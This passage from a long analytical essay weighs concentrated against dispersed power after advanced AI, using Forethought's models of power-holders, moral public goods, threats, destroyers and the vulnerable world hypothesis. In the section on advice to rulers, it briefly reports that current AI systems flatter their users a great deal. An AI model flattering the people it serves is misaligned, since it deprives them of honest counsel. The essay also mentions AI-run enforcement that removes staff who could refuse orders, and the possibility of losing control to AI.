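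Views that look similar can be the hardest to reconcile. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each strike a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship would serve both gods.

Even with perfect resource-compatibility, two parties with linear preferences can make only limited gains from trade. If each controls one galaxy and they find a way of using both that is almost ideal for both views, each gets about two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. To gain a hundredfold this way, a hundred such parties would have to find a single use of their resources that was close to ideal for all of them.

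Wealth may make this problem more common. As people grow richer, they satisfy their diminishing preferences first, then spend more and more on whatever they value linearly. That might be other people's happiness, but it might also be copies of themselves, shrines to themselves or having more galaxies than their neighbour. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. On that guess, if one person in 10,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up one in 1,000 of the people competing for distant galaxies.

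Polarization can also leave people with little to trade. In Pelc's example, a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can each do what the other wants and give up little, because neither cares much about the other's cause. When opinions on diet, software, religion and climate all follow party loyalty, people are rarely so indifferent to each other's causes. Ten thousand power-holders in two camps that disagree about everything would have less to trade than a few dozen who care most about unrelated causes.

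### How many power-holders are enough?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) turns the argument about a minority into a simple model with three types of power-holders. "Bodhisattvas" hold the best values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. Rivals also have linear preferences over distant resources, but their aims, such as keeping space empty, are not resource-compatible with the bodhisattvas'. Everyone else is an "easygoer" with diminishing preferences, who cares about the Milky Way but not much about the rest of the universe.

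The power-holders then buy the resources of space at an auction. Easygoers bid up the price of everything nearby, which leaves the distant galaxies cheap. B bodhisattvas and R rivals divide these galaxies in proportion to their numbers, so the bodhisattvas get a share of B/(B + R). Only this share counts as valuable in the model.

Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q the proportion of rivals, and N the number of power-holders, picked at random. The chance that all N are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and the distant galaxies then produce nothing of value. Otherwise at least one person competes for them. Bodhisattvas make up p/(p + q) of all the people who would compete, so that is the share they win on average. Their expected share overall is therefore

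p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Power-holders | Expected share won by the best values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.50 |

When there are few power-holders, each extra one is another chance of including a bodhisattva, so the expected share grows almost in proportion to their number, N. Once the group is large enough that it almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or rival, adding more people only makes the result less variable. With these numbers, rule by a committee of a hundred is a hundred times better than rule by one person, but still loses nearly everything that sharing power more widely would have achieved.

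Nobody knows p, so Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those begin with the right intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Averaged over this range, each tenfold increase in the number of power-holders adds about the same value, until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them. This result assumes that rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas.

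That assumption matters more than any other in the model. Suppose bodhisattvas still make up one person in 10,000, but a tenth of the population are rivals, which is roughly what MacAskill and Moorhouse's guess implies if everyone else with linear preferences is a rival. The expected share then levels off at 0.001 with about fifty power-holders. That is still ten times the expected share under a single ruler, but the best values get almost nothing either way. Forethought accepts that a few bodhisattvas achieve little if more than a tenth of power-holders are rivals.

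A second benefit of many power-holders is that they may think better. A dictator may hear only from flatterers, human or artificial, while equals can safely disagree with each other. Forethought thinks that tens or hundreds of power-holders would provide most of this benefit, if they argue with each other and don't listen only to their own admirers.

Some power-holders might also develop a rare moral view well enough to convince others. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a related argument from a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, that society gains when some people explore unusual moral visions because a few may turn out to be real advances, though most will be mistakes. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at around 10,000 power-holders, because at least one of them would probably be curious enough to have AI systems search every known moral view,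 including those no power-holder held.

Overall, Forethought suggests that the best number of power-holders is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000. The lower end reflects the danger that a large group will include someone bent on destruction. Even a million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive today. If the model is right, it gives a strong reason to prevent a coup by a few people and a much weaker reason to object to a broad oligarchy. Forethought similarly concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing rising inequality of wealth.

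Forethought guesses that the true optimum is higher than this range, and does not treat the range as a target, because its estimate leaves out the unfairness of extreme concentration and the possibility that the methods people use to seize power favour bad rulers. The estimate also assumes that the best moral view is linear, and more diversity would probably help if it isn't.

The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that power-holders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population. People who seize power together usually know each other and come from similar backgrounds. They may work for the same AI company or serve in the same administration. If 10,000 power-holders had only 100 independent outlooks among them, the expected share in the table would fall from 0.43 to about 0.01.

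Adding power-holders would not make up for a route to power that selects against bodhisattvas. Suppose the route made bodhisattvas ten times rarer, one in 100,000, and left rivals as common as before. The share would then level off at 0.09, however many people held power. The number of power-holders is therefore a poor measure of how dispersed power is unless we also know how they gained it.

### Goods that everyone values a little

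The bodhisattva model requires at least one power-holder with unusually good values. The argument in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works even if every power-holder is fairly selfish. Moral public goods are things that many people want for moral reasons but that nobody values enough to pay for alone, such as the end of factory farming or the relief of poverty in distant countries. Paul Christiano coined the term, and Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

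Suppose each of N people values a dollar spent on some private good at 1, and a dollar spent on the shared good at m, where m is less than 1. Nobody acting alone will pay for the shared good, because it means giving up 1 to gain m. If all N people agree to move a dollar each, every one of them still gives up 1 but now gains m × N. The agreement is worth making only if m × N is at least 1, or

N ≥ 1/m

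If people care a thousand times more about their private goods than about a shared good, at least a thousand of them have to join a deal to fund the shared good. A sole ruler with the same preferences would never fund it, however rich.

Forethought illustrates this with $100 trillion and three things to buy. People want basics such as food and shelter, which have diminishing returns. They also want simulated copies of themselves, which they value linearly, and they place a very small linear value on a shared good, such as new civilizations full of happy people. If a person spends x on basics and y on copies, and everyone together spends g on the shared good, that person's satisfaction is

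√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

After x dollars of spending on basics, the next dollar adds 1/(2√x) in value. This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar's worth of copies, when x reaches $400. A single owner of all $100 trillion therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. To that owner, a dollar of the shared good would be worth one five-billionth as much as a dollar's worth of copies.

If the money is instead divided equally among 10 billion people, each has $10,000. Without coordination, each person reasons as the single owner did and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. If they can coordinate, each dollar one person contributes to the shared good is matched by a dollar from each of the others. The resulting $10 billion of the shared good is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. They therefore stop buying copies and cut basics to $100 each,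 the point at which the next dollar of basics is also worth 0.05.

| Who holds the $100 trillion | Basics | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction, by their own standards, from 260 to 505, without anyone becoming more generous or learning anything new about morality. But with these preferences, the shared good is worth buying only if at least five billion people take part, so a million power-holders would buy none of it.

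Forethought thinks that people might well value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a ratio of a few billion is somewhat plausible. Its paper on moral diversity uses ratios of up to a million, which is one reason its optimal number of power-holders goes no higher than that. If the larger ratios are right, that number is far too low.

The calculation also assumes that people will pay what they agreed to. In the example, someone who spent the whole $10,000 privately while everyone else contributed would have a satisfaction of about 755 instead of 505. Everyone has the same incentive to do this, and if everyone does, each person's satisfaction falls back to 260.

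Governments deal with free-riding by collecting taxes, which Forethought considers the most promising method for moral public goods too. Voluntary schemes do much worse. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. Forethought modelled a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect if 90% sign. If they value the shared good 1% as much as their private goods, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because each person hopes that others will make up the 90%. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeds, even though each would gain $900 for every dollar paid. Better technology could make free-riding easier, because people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay.

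This argument therefore supports spreading power widely only if some authority can make people contribute. Such an authority would also create a danger, because anyone who captured a government that could tax the whole world would already have much of what a sole ruler needs.

Spreading power widely can be worse than having a single ruler if people cannot coordinate. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and private and shared goods both have diminishing returns. Each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x is their private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. A sole owner spends about 1 unit on the shared good, because private spending becomes less attractive as it grows. If a hundred people have 1 unit each and cannot coordinate, they spend a total of about 0.01 units on it, because each is still poor enough to want more for themselves. If they can coordinate, they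 spend 50.

With some preferences, the shared good gets the most funding when one person owns everything. Suppose each person insists on keeping one unit for private use and has no private use for more. Out of 1,000 units, a sole owner would spend 999 on the shared good, while a hundred people would spend 900, even with perfect coordination, because they would keep a hundred for themselves. Forethought also considers cooperation with distant agents that one cannot affect, which might give a sole ruler another reason to fund shared goods.

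The distribution of power may also make no difference. Many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and they rarely give more when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others. If everyone spent 5% on shared goods regardless of the price, a sole owner of $100 trillion would spend $5 trillion on them, and so would 10 billion people who held the same total wealth, whether or not they coordinated. Forethought thinks this fairly describes how people behave now. It expects linear preferences to matter more once people are extremely rich, but the modest giving of today's billionaires does little to support that.

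### What remains if no moral view is correct

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument and the bodhisattva model both rely on the idea of a best moral view. Many readers will reject that idea because they either think there are no moral facts or distrust anyone who claims to know them.

Most of the reasoning still holds if "the best values" is replaced with "my values", or more precisely, the values a person would hold after reflection, because the formula doesn't assume that any particular view is correct. People have the same reason to want many power-holders if their view is rare, they want distant resources that most people don't care about, and they cannot tell in advance who will rule. This applies to a religious minority or a committed environmentalist as much as to a utilitarian.

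The trade argument for having more power-holders holds much less well for people whose views are common. If 60% of people shared someone's values, a ruler picked at random would have a 60% chance of sharing them too, and trade could improve on that by less than a factor of two. Pelc adds that moral trade is always second best for the people who make it. Someone who likes raspberries benefits if others prefer blueberries, but someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would like everyone to agree. If a person were sure the future ruler shared their values, the trade argument would give them no reason to want more power-holders. They would need another reason, such as the unfairness of one person deciding for everyone.

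The case for moral public goods requires only that people share some aims and differ in others, whether or not any moral view is correct. Coordination then leaves each contributor better off by their own standards. Whether an outsider should welcome the result depends on what the shared aims are. As Forethought notes, people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer to coordinate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values the good of the nation a hundred times more than the good of humanity would do better to coordinate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

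If there is no correct moral view, a person may also seem to have good reason to seek power for themselves, since nobody else is likely to end up with exactly the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer by considering someone with a billionth of the world's power. Even increasing that share a hundredfold over a lifetime would improve the future by only about a millionth as much as total control would. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such a person could do more good by helping humanity survive and make better decisions, if people's values tend to converge. This is a reasonable answer for almost everyone, but it fails for the few people who might gain control of the most advanced AI, because their share of power could grow from a small fraction to nearly all of it.

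## What bargaining among many powers can cost

People with different moral views can make threats as well as offers, and a few may prefer destruction to any deal. Even when power-holders mean well, competition among them can lead to a future none of them wanted, or they can vote to forbid what a minority values most.

### Threats

Unlike a trade, which leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, a threat leaves its target worse off than if the person making it had never existed, whether or not the target gives in.

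Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a lot. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If Bob agrees, he loses the resources, and if he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals suffer.

A threat can be hard to tell from a trade. If a farmer keeps hens in cages because cages are cheap, Bob can pay the farmer to free them, and both gain. If someone builds the cages only because Bob will pay to empty them, that is extortion, though an outsider would see the same cages and the same payment.

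Threats can win concessions even if nobody carries them out, as Nash's theory implies. But the threats people carry out could do far more damage. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources carrying out threats in the most harmful way possible, and the other 99% on good things. If harms and benefits count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of a possible 100. If harms count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. In general, if harms count w times as much as benefits, the future is worse than nothing once the share spent on carrying out threats exceeds 1/(1 + w).

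Harms might count for more than benefits for several reasons. Many people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Causing intense suffering may also take fewer resources than creating an equal amount of happiness. On some moral views, good and bad are added up separately, and there is a limit to how much good a future can contain but no limit to how much bad. Once a future reaches that limit, more good things cannot make up for further harm.

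One reply is that people who never give in to threats give others little reason to make them. But the technology that Forethought expects to make contracts unbreakable could do the same for threats. If Alice has bound herself to punish refusal by making animals suffer, and Bob has bound himself to refuse, the animals suffer even though neither of them wants that. People with the best values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

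Laws against extortion would help. Most legal systems punish blackmail and threats of violence, and recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. However, Forethought points out that no legal system yet rules out threats like Alice's, perhaps because the line is hard to draw objectively. In the example of the cages, a court would need to know what the person would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

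Nobody has a good estimate of how many threats people would carry out. Forethought has not studied the question closely, and researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. This is a serious gap in the case for dispersed power, because on some moral views, carrying out even a small percentage of threats would be enough to make an otherwise good future bad.

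Concentrating power would remove most of this problem, because a sole ruler would have no rivals to extort or fear. But a ruler who wanted animals or people to suffer could still make them suffer.

### Power-holders who could destroy everything

Forethought extends the bodhisattva model by adding a fourth type of power-holder, the destroyer, to the bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. In this version, the future is worth nothing if the group contains even one destroyer.

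A destroyer might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state. The collapse would spread and destroy everything it reached. Another destroyer might start a race to colonise space that wasted most of space's resources. Some destroyers would want these outcomes for their own sake, while others would recklessly risk them to extort something.

Let d be the proportion of destroyers in the population. As before, p is the proportion of bodhisattvas, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of power-holders. The expected share won by the best values is then

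p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The first term in the square brackets is the chance that the group contains no destroyer. The second is the chance that it contains only easygoers. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Power-holders | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
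| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Adding people to a small group helps because the group probably has no bodhisattva yet. A new member might be the first, and a destroyer would have little to ruin. In a large group that already has bodhisattvas, each new member adds almost nothing but the risk of a destroyer.

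Forethought's "wild guess" is that destroyers make up somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. On this guess, extra power-holders raise the expected value of the future until there are about 10,000 of them, and gradually lower it after that. If bodhisattvas and rivals are as common as in the table, a million power-holders would still achieve an expected share of about 0.22, compared with 0.0001 for a sole ruler.

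If everyone alive held power, even the lowest rate would imply about 80 destroyers, and the model would give a value of zero. This result depends on every power-holder being able to destroy the world alone, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. In the most plausible story, a destroyer goes to a distant part of space and acts in secret. The other power-holders could prevent this by letting nobody leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

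People can also share power without sharing access to weapons. Billions of voters can choose a government without any of them having the ability to launch a missile. The risk from destroyers therefore depends on how many people can act without anyone's permission, which may be far fewer than have a say in decisions.

### Cheap weapons and the case for a monopoly

Keeping weapons away from most people is only possible if the weapons are hard to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs based on it need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such bombs today. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then have destroyed a city each,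 out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The present world is vulnerable because police cannot reliably stop every small group, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

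Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5–10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in the worst cases a single remaining attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection would require far more effective policing and global governance. In one imagined system, everyone wears a camera and microphone, and AI software alerts human officers to suspicious activity. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

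A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* (2025), uses similar reasoning to defend concentration. It argues that advanced AI could design cheap weapons that have no practical defence. For example, an attacker might release two pathogens at once, while defenders would have to prepare for every possible combination. Mutual deterrence works less well as the number of armed parties grows. Training a given AI system also becomes cheaper every year, so the longer enforcement is delayed, the more invasive it has to be. The post concludes that a central authority, probably the US and Chinese governments, would need to get the strongest AI first and prevent everyone else from building weapons with it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) also argues that broad access to AI that can design new weapons and better AI is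 unlikely to remain stable.

A commenter on the 2025 post replied that small groups will be able to harm the strongest states but never defeat them, and that this is good. The commenter argued that rulers stopped exploiting ordinary people only when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. This history is doubtful, since China had gunpowder by the ninth century and kept its emperors for another thousand years. A weapon that protects its owner from the government also endangers the owner's neighbours. But the commenter is right that an authority nobody can harm has little reason to keep its promises.

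A better reply is that enforcement could be narrow. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to solve international problems that would cause devastation if left unsolved. An agency that inspected laboratories and data centres for weapons work would not need to control taxes, religion or distant galaxies. If several states ran it jointly, none could use it for another purpose without the others' consent.

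The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weak example of a body with a narrow mandate. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds this help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons. But it cannot use force against states that defy it.

Narrow, joint enforcement might come too late. After decades of negotiation, the Cold War superpowers had made only limited progress on nuclear disarmament, although both accepted that the danger was real. If a blog post explained how to misuse a new laboratory result, the world might have only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but whoever captured the government could switch it on. A single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also meet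 the requirements of the vulnerable world hypothesis, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer joint control.

The weapons argument is a good reason to restrict access to some technologies, but it supports a monopoly on force more strongly than a monopoly on decisions. The two monopolies may be hard to separate if the AI systems that can design weapons also run the economy and advise governments. Whoever controlled access to those systems would then have power over much more than weapons.

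### Competition that nobody steers

Farming spread even though it probably made most people's lives worse. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, those in power fail to bargain, and competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because any outcome within the bargaining range of those in power is a chosen one.

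Assadi's examples of how this could happen again are speculative. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve into ever more devoted workers, and they might stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage. In space, people who used resources for art or happiness might lose out to settlers who put all of theirs into claiming more territory.

Modern societies often seem to resist such pressure. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it could help their economies. Assadi argues that societies have this freedom because most people now live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient customs, but that it may not last. If growth stopped while the population kept rising, people might again have little left to spend on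 anything but survival.

Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a lasting advantage for defence over attack. With a strong enough defence, a society could ignore its competitors. The people of some remote islands, for example, kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

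P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these safeguards has a 40% chance of arising when the earlier ones do not, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Even with a 70% chance for each, it is about 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, and they assume that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. But they support Assadi's point that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the safeguards.

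A sole ruler could stop this kind of competition, and so could separate parties who agreed on limits and enforced them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. On a much larger scale, states agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

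Technology might make such agreements easier to enforce. States could put money into escrow and lose it if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote harmless-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that contained a hidden trick. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real weapon, so a state could have used it to take credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones.

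Assadi advises caution about solving the problem with a world government, because it would increase the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, since competition helped produce the present world, which has many good things in it.

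### Majorities that ban what minorities most value

Dispersed power can also prevent moral trade when a majority decides for everyone. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that someone who thinks only pleasure matters might see this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Similarly, a future majority might forbid the kinds of life or experience that a minority values most, perhaps because the majority finds them strange.

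Suppose 90 people mildly dislike an activity and would each gain 1 unit from a ban, while 10 others value the activity and would each lose 50 units. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the ban passes 90 to 10. The majority gains 90 units in total and the minority loses 500.

Trade could reverse this result. If each member of the minority paid 18 units, every member of the majority could receive 2 units in return for allowing the activity. That is twice what the ban gave them, and each member of the minority would still gain 32. But the majority might refuse the deal on principle, or take the money and vote for the ban next year.

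If the minority had a secure right to the activity from the start, it would not need to pay. The majority would have to offer at least 500 units to end the activity, but it would gain only 90 units from ending it, so the activity would continue.

Bargaining therefore protects a minority only if the minority has a good outside option. If the majority's law applies whenever talks fail, a minority banned by that law enters the talks with nothing. Constitutional rights or territory of its own would put it in a stronger position. A veto over everyone's decisions would also protect it, but if every member of a large group had one, any member could block a good agreement and demand concessions. In the bargain over the galaxies described earlier, the utilitarians would be safer if they owned the distant galaxies than if they could veto what the majority did in the Milky Way.

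The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought expects people to be much harder to satisfy once they are very rich and mostly want more of the things for which each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last.

Measures to stop people from causing mass destruction could make bans imposed by a majority more harmful. Today people can often avoid a ban by breaking it quietly or moving to another country. Bostrom warns that constant surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. If a world government ran such a system, people could not escape a ban by moving abroad.

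But a society that never let majorities ban anything would also be dangerous. It could not outlaw slavery if slave owners objected, or stop Alice from mistreating animals to extort money from Bob. A constitution has to distinguish acts that harm others from those that merely offend them, and people with different moral views will disagree about which acts are which.

### Comparing like with like

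A sole ruler could stop extortion, keep weapons away from people bent on destruction and end wasteful competition. A federation with courts, weapons inspections and secure minority rights might do the same and still leave many people with bargaining power. Comparing a wise ruler with a lawless scramble for power, or a well-run federation with a cruel dictatorship, doesn't help much in deciding whether power should be concentrated, because it mostly shows that good government is better than bad.

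The amount of bargaining can also change greatly while the number of rulers stays the same. Suppose two governments jointly control the most capable AI systems. If they use them only to prevent anyone from making catastrophic weapons, other countries, companies and religious groups can keep their property and trade with one another. Power becomes extremely concentrated if the two governments also decide who may own land, settle in space or use AI at all, because everyone else then depends on their goodwill.

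The case for narrow enforcement therefore depends on whether it can stay narrow. Police forces and inspection agencies have so far consisted of people who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. If AI systems did this work, the governments in charge could extend their control without having to persuade staff to cooperate.

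## Whether a sole ruler would share anyway

A ruler who doesn't have to bargain might still give other people what they want, contrary to an assumption behind the case against concentrated power. People often give away things they could have kept. Parents spend years raising children who will never do as much for them, and some rich people leave their fortunes to hospitals. A ruler who controlled almost everything could do far more for others than any parent or donor, and would hardly notice what they gave up.

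### How far weak goodwill would go

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who grow richer to first satisfy the preferences that have diminishing returns. An extremely rich person with even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend almost all their wealth on it.

Suppose a ruler owns $100 trillion. After spending x dollars privately, the ruler values the next private dollar at 1/x, but always values a dollar spent on other people at one trillionth. This goodwill is so weak that after the first million dollars of private spending, the ruler still values the next private dollar a million times more than a dollar for anyone else. But beyond $1 trillion of private spending, the ruler values a dollar spent on other people more, so they get the remaining $99 trillion. If the ruler were a thousand times richer, other people would get all but 0.001% of the money.

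If the ruler also wants shrines, and another dollar's worth of them is worth two trillionths however many there already are, other people get nothing at any level of wealth. The ruler is as kind as before but now has a want that can never be satisfied. An ideological aim, such as converting every settled planet to one religion, would have the same effect.

Today's billionaires give away only about 6% of their investment income. Richer people hardly give a larger share to charity than poorer people do, and within rich countries they may give a smaller share.

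If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger than in 2025, a ruler who owned all of it and gave away 6% of its output would still provide about $860,000 a year for each person alive today. People who mainly want comfort, health and safety could do very well under such a ruler. But the ruler alone would decide what happened to the other 94%, and anyone else who cared about how people use distant galaxies would have no say.

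The argument that a ruler would share because it costs little also assumes that the ruler has no rivals. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…* (2026), a written debate between Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it, the latter argues that competing rulers would devote all their resources to the contest, and that those who cared least about ordinary people would win. Herd expects such a contest to be brief, and thinks that giving people even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make them richer than ever.

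### Giving when nobody can refuse

Economists have studied sharing with two games. In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. In an ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much people share because they have to.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, the first player offered 40% of the money, and the second player rejected 16% of offers. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) found that when the second player cannot refuse, the first player gives away about 28% on average, whereas a purely selfish player would give nothing. On these averages, removing the right to refuse lowers the offer by about 12 percentage points, leaving more than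 two-thirds of it.

More than a third of the dictators in Engel's data gave nothing, while about one in twenty gave everything. The average is useful when thousands of people each decide about a little money, because the generous make up for the stingy, but a world with a sole ruler would depend on one person's choice.

Dictators also give less when the rules let them take money from the other player, as a sole ruler always could. *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust, except that it had missed this significant fall in giving. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that people gave about half as much when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, so some generosity in these games is probably an attempt to look good.

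The sums in these experiments are usually small. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that first players offered a smaller share when there was more money to divide, so generosity with small sums may not carry over to a ruler who controls the world's wealth. But players in a laboratory usually have a use for the money they keep, while a ruler may already have everything money can buy. The players are also mostly ordinary people who did nothing to obtain their position, unlike someone who has just taken over the world.

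### Whether security makes rulers kinder

Most absolute rulers have behaved much worse than the average player in a dictator game. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that this record is misleading because it comes from rulers who were frightened, badly informed and short of resources. A monarch who lost power risked torture and death, often along with the whole family. Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs most when facing financial ruin. In the Soviet Union, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years.

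A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, could get accurate answers to any question and would not need anyone's labour or land. Herd thinks most people care more about helping others than about hurting them, and would become better over decades or centuries in that position. On this view, competition for power corrupts people, and secure power "purifies" them. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and of a truly horrible one at 1–10%.

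These odds are guesses, as Herd admits. The historical support is also weak, since everything Herd knows about Russian serfdom comes from asking AI models.

The most direct experimental test counts against the idea that a sole ruler would share. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) put some participants in charge of others and let them decide everyone's pay. Leaders could raise their own pay by reducing the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In another with 240, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too. None of these leaders faced rivals or risked losing their position, so competition cannot explain the result. But the experiments were short and the participants wanted the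 money, so they cannot show what a ruler who already had everything they wanted would do after a century.

In the debate, cousin_it points out that King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horrifically. Since his character was the same in both cases, cousin_it concludes that the difference came mostly from how much power he had over each group. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need to force anyone to collect it. This is a fair reply about forced labour, but it doesn't give the ruler a reason to help. As cousin_it notes, the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that didn't protect them. A ruler with territory to spare might also prefer to create new, more agreeable beings to live there.

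One commenter on Herd's essay objected that rulers who hurt people for a little extra profit have already shown that they care little about others. Herd replied that a little concern is enough once helping people costs almost nothing. That is true of food, medicine and housing, but not of anything the ruler wants in unlimited amounts, such as the shrines.

Another commenter doubted that comfort improves people. People often work on themselves because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment could put off moral reflection forever. The commenter imagined a three-year-old whose AI granted every wish, and who faced only the difficulties they asked for. Few people would expect that child to become a wise adult. An adult ruler would start with more sense, but would be just as free to avoid anything unpleasant.

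### Advice and equals

Good advice would help only a ruler who wanted to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. The buyer may suspect that years of moral reflection would convince them the money should have gone to a stranger in greater need. Most people would buy the present anyway. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their outlook, and more often ask how to achieve their aims than whether those aims are right.

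Rulers may not want an honest AI. In the debate, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic let it use the company's models without restrictions. Herd thinks a superintelligent system would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But Herd concedes that current AI systems flatter their users a great deal, that leaders tend to surround themselves with human flatterers, and that people often avoid those who raise painful questions.

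A ruler could also prevent themselves from ever changing their mind. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that future people may be able to choose exactly what they believe and want. A religious zealot might choose to be so certain of their faith that no evidence could shake it. Herd's argument depends on centuries of open-minded reflection, which would not happen if the ruler made such a choice in the first year.

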